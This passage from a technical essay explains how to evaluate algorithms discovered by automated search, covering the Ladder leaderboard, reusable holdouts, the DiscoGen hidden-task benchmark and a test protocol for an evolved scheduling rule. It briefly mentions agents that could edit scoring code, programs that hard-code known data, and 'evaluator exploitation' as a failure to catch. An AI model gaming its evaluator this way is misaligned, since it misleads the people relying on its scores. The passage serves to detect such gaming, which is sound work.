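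Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed the first for contest leaderboards. It works as follows:

1. The organiser sets a step size, say 1 percentage point, and keeps a record of the best published score, say 80%.
2. A team submits a candidate, and the organiser scores it on the private test.
3. If the score beats the published best by more than one step, the organiser rounds it to a whole number of steps and publishes it as the new best.
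4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best.

The evaluation therefore returns 80% for a candidate that scores 80.6%. A candidate that scores 81.3% raises the published best to 81%, and the evaluation also returns 81% for a later candidate that scores 81.9%.

With 1-point steps, the published best can rise only about 100 times, however many candidates the team submits. The team usually learns only that a candidate didn't improve enough, which is too little information to combine lucky guesses into a high score. For k submissions and n test cases, the error of the published best grows at most as (ln k / n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) when the organiser publishes every score.

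For example, with 1,000 submissions and 5-point steps, the Ladder's proof requires about 50,000 cases to guarantee with 95% confidence that the published best score is within 10 points of the truth. If the organiser publishes every score, the bound for adaptive searches requires about 670,000 cases.

Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that needs no step size. It compares the new candidate with the current best case by case, and publishes a new score only if the average improvement exceeds its standard error. They applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the top ten hardly changed. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so the result shows mainly that the Ladder does honest contestants little harm. A simulated attack that combined random guesses gives better evidence that the Ladder prevents inflation. The attack greatly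 inflated the score on an ordinary leaderboard, but only slightly on the Ladder.

A team with several accounts can get around the limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An evolutionary search with ten islands should therefore use one Ladder for all of them. The Ladder is also better for occasional checks than for guiding a search, because it gives no individual score to candidates that fall short of the best.

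The second mechanism is the reusable holdout from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. It needs an open set of cases, which the search can use freely, and a private set. Each check has four steps:

1. Calculate the candidate's average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points, report the open score. A little random noise in the threshold hides exactly where it lies.
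3. If they differ by more, report the private score with some noise added, and take one unit from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Checking a candidate that does equally well on both sets reveals almost nothing about the private cases, and only overfitted candidates use up the budget. The number of safe checks can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the private set if few candidates overfit.

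The paper tests this on data with 10,000 open cases, 10,000 private cases and 10,000 features, none of them related to the right answer. A simulated analyst used the private set to confirm features, picked the 500 confirmed features that seemed most predictive on the open set, and combined them into a classifier. An ordinary private set gave this classifier an accuracy of over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. The reusable holdout's estimate was off by no more than about 4 points, the threshold in that experiment. When 20 of the features were predictive, the analyst still found a good classifier using the reusable holdout.

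In evolutionary code search, the open set would be the instances used in the search, on which the winner's score is often inflated. Frequent checks could use up the budget quickly. Both mechanisms protect only against overfitting to the particular instances drawn, not against a change in their size or distribution.

### Hidden tasks

A user can usually test a packing or scheduling rule on other sizes and distributions by generating new instances, and an instance space analysis can show where the rule outperforms the alternatives. Testing a learning algorithm requires whole new training problems, which take much longer to build. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, which assembles such problems automatically from existing datasets and code.

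DiscoGen has two nested loops. In the inner loop, an algorithm trains one model on one dataset, and the system scores the model on that dataset's test cases. In the search loop, an agent rewrites the algorithm, using the inner-loop scores from several known datasets. When the search ends, the final algorithm trains new models on hidden datasets. For example, an agent might use ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to develop a way to measure an image classifier's errors, and the system would then test that measure by using it to train a classifier on CIFAR-100.

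The known datasets have test cases that the models didn't train on. A good score on those shows that the trained model works on new pictures from the same collection, but not that the algorithm works on other collections, because the agent used those scores to improve the algorithm.

In a reinforcement learning example from Goldie and colleagues, the agent must write two files, one for the loss function, which training uses to adjust the network, and one for the network's design. Both start as empty templates. The agent can experiment on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and Freeway, a simple video game. The hidden test uses Pusher, a simulated robot arm, and Craftax, a survival game. The agent can edit other files, such as the training loop, but DiscoGen restores the originals before the hidden test, so changing the scoring code can't help.

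DiscoGen generates the code for the hidden datasets only after the search ends, so the files contain nothing about them that an agent could use to adjust its algorithm during the search. Some contamination is still possible because the datasets are public. Goldie and colleagues plan a private version with undisclosed datasets.

DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks, but this count is a poor measure of their variety. Language modelling, one of its 14 domains, has only four datasets. Each can be known, hidden or unused, which gives 3⁴ = 81 arrangements, of which 50 have at least one known and one hidden dataset. There are also 7 choices of which parts of the algorithm to rewrite, 2 kinds of network, 3 goals and 2 starting points, so the same four datasets yield 50 × 7 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 4,200 tasks. About 98% of the 99 billion tasks come from a single domain, in which several agents learn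 together.

Goldie and colleagues chose a small fixed set of tasks, called DiscoBench, for comparing agents. They tested three open language models from 2025 against standard algorithms designed by humans. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the differences between scores matter. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

| | Attempts that worked | Known datasets | Hidden datasets |
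|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |

The standard algorithms' lead over DeepSeek, the best of the models, grew from 98 points on known datasets to 146 on hidden ones. This is only a modest sign of narrow adaptation, because each rating is uncertain by about 20 points and GPT-OSS moved closer to the standard algorithms. The failed attempts provide more direct evidence, since many of those programs hard-coded the dimensions of the known data and could not run on anything else.

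A further experiment tested whether tuning an agent's prompt on more tasks makes the prompt more general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the prompt of a DeepSeek agent 30 times, aiming for high scores on hidden datasets. In one version, all 30 revisions used the same task, while others spread them over 5, 10 or 30 tasks. The researchers then tested the prompts on DiscoBench, including domains not used in the tuning.

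| Tasks used for tuning | Familiar domains, known datasets | Familiar domains, hidden datasets | New domains, hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

Tuning a prompt on more tasks led to better results on hidden datasets, even in new domains. The advantage in new domains was small, since a 41-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons, and the uncertainty ranges for 1 and 30 tasks overlap. Choosing a prompt by its score on the known datasets would have selected the wrong one. The prompt tuned on 5 tasks scored best on those datasets but was 89 points behind the 30-task prompt on hidden datasets in the same domains.

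### Scale and proof

An evaluation cascade saves money on large tests, but a user who wants to predict performance at full scale also needs to see how results change with model size. Suppose a training method saves 8% of the cost on a model with 100 million parameters, 4% at 400 million and 2% at 1.6 billion. The saving halves each time the model grows fourfold, so we would expect only about 0.5% at 25.6 billion. A test at any one size would have missed this pattern. But the trend can't predict new kinds of failure, such as the attention problem that Moonshot had to fix when it used Muon on a trillion-parameter model.

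A proof avoids this kind of extrapolation, but it suits some claims better than others. For example, someone might prove that a scheduling rule never takes more than twice the shortest possible time. That guarantee would cover every list of jobs, but the rule could still be slower than the usual one on every ordinary day. To prove that a rule saves 7% on average, someone would have to describe ordinary days mathematically, and the proof would apply only as far as that description was accurate.

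### A protocol for an evolved scheduling rule

Suppose a factory has ten machines, and a search has evolved a rule that decides which waiting job a free machine takes next. Each instance is one day's jobs, and the evaluator is a simulator that adds up how late the jobs finish. On the instances used in the search, total lateness is 8% lower with this rule than with the best standard rule.

The number of test instances depends on the smallest gain worth having, g, and on how much the gain varies from day to day, with standard deviation s. If both rules schedule the same days, the number needed is about

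n = (a + b)² × (s/g)²,

where a depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm and b on the accepted risk of missing a real gain. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, (a + b)² is about 10.5. The protocol below makes eight such comparisons, so we divide the 5% by eight, which raises it to 16.1. If s is 10 points and g is 2, each comparison needs about 400 instances.

Testing both rules on the same days greatly reduces the number of days needed. If total lateness varies by 30% from day to day and each rule schedules different days, the test needs about 7,300 days per rule. Blum and Hardt compare candidates case by case for the same reason.

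| Level of transfer | Test | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New draws | New days at the same factory | 400 instances |
| 2. New sizes | 5, 20 and 50 machines | 400 instances each |
| 3. New distributions | Bursts of arrivals, a few very long jobs, tight deadlines, and another factory's records | 400 instances each |
| 4. A different task | Deciding which machine to service first | 12 searches from the evolved rule, 12 from an ordinary program, 12 from that program plus generic advice |
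| 5. A stated principle | New rules written from a one-sentence description, without the code | 10 rules, on the level 3 instances |

In the reuse test (Level 4), the number of searches matters more than the number of instances. If the results of similar searches vary by 3 points, each group needs about 12 searches to detect a useful advantage of 4 points.

Evaluators should also compare the rule with baselines that get the same budget of language-model tokens and simulator time. One is the starting rule with only its constants tuned, which estimates the most that tuning alone can achieve. The others are independent sampling and a greedy search that always edits the best program so far. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, and a greedy search nearly matched the best of them. Simple baselines don't always do so well. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues'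 tests, agents that started afresh each time stopped improving at about the 65th percentile, while evolution on the same hardware reached the 76th.

Three tests help explain a result. Removing each part of the rule in turn shows which parts produce the gain. Converting all times from minutes to seconds should not change any decision, and if it does, the rule depends on its units. Refitting the constants on days from each new workload that are kept separate from the test days shows whether the rule's structure still works when the old constants don't.

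The order of work is as important as the tests:

1. Before the search, the team writes down the smallest gain worth having, the planned tests and how it will interpret the results.
2. The search uses one set of instances, and the team chooses the winner on another. Any checks on a private set along the way go through the Ladder.
3. The team freezes the winner, the baselines and the altered versions for the ablations.
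4. Someone outside the team generates the test instances and releases the other factory's records.
5. Every program runs once on the test. A separate checker confirms that each schedule completes every job and never gives a machine two jobs at once.
6. If the team changes the rule after seeing the results, it needs a new test.

Levels 1 to 3 contain 3,200 instances. Testing ten programs on all of them would mean simulating 32,000 days, which would take about nine hours on one processor at one second per simulated day. The 36 searches at level 4 are likely to need far more computing time, so a team that only wants to schedule jobs can leave them out.

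The table shows how to read the results. Percentages are gains over the best standard rule.

| Search instances | New draws | Other sizes and workloads | Deciding check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | 0% | Rescoring on new draws removes the gain | Noise |
| 8% | 7% | 6% | The starting rule gains as much with tuned constants | Tuning |
| 8% | 7% | −3% | The schedules are valid | Narrow adaptation |
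| 8% | 7% | 6% | The tuned starting rule gains only 2% | General solution |
| Any | Any | Any | Searches from the rule beat both other groups at level 4 | Exaptation |
| 8% | 8% | 8% | The separate checker rejects the schedules | Evaluator exploitation |

More than one verdict can be true. For example, better constants can give an old rule a general advantage. Results will often be mixed, such as gains on six of the seven other sizes and workloads. The team should then say where the rule fails instead of hiding the failure in an average. With 400 instances, each gain has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a measured gain of 0.5% rules out a true gain of 2%, but a measured gain of 1% doesn't.

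A trial in the factory should come last. Only one rule can run on a given day, so the trial can't use the more efficient method of comparing rules on the same day. Even a single comparison would take about 4,700 days with each rule to detect a 2% gain, or about 190 days with each to detect a 10% gain. The trial is more useful for finding problems that the simulator leaves out, such as workers who ignore a schedule that changes every few minutes.

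Somebody had to think of maintenance before the level 4 test could be written. For the rule, failing it rules out only one use, and no test fixed in advance can cover every future use. A team can make later tests easy by keeping its evaluator, its notes and the programs it rejected, so that anyone with a new problem can try those programs on it. Ten thousand programs of 5 kilobytes each take up only 50 megabytes.
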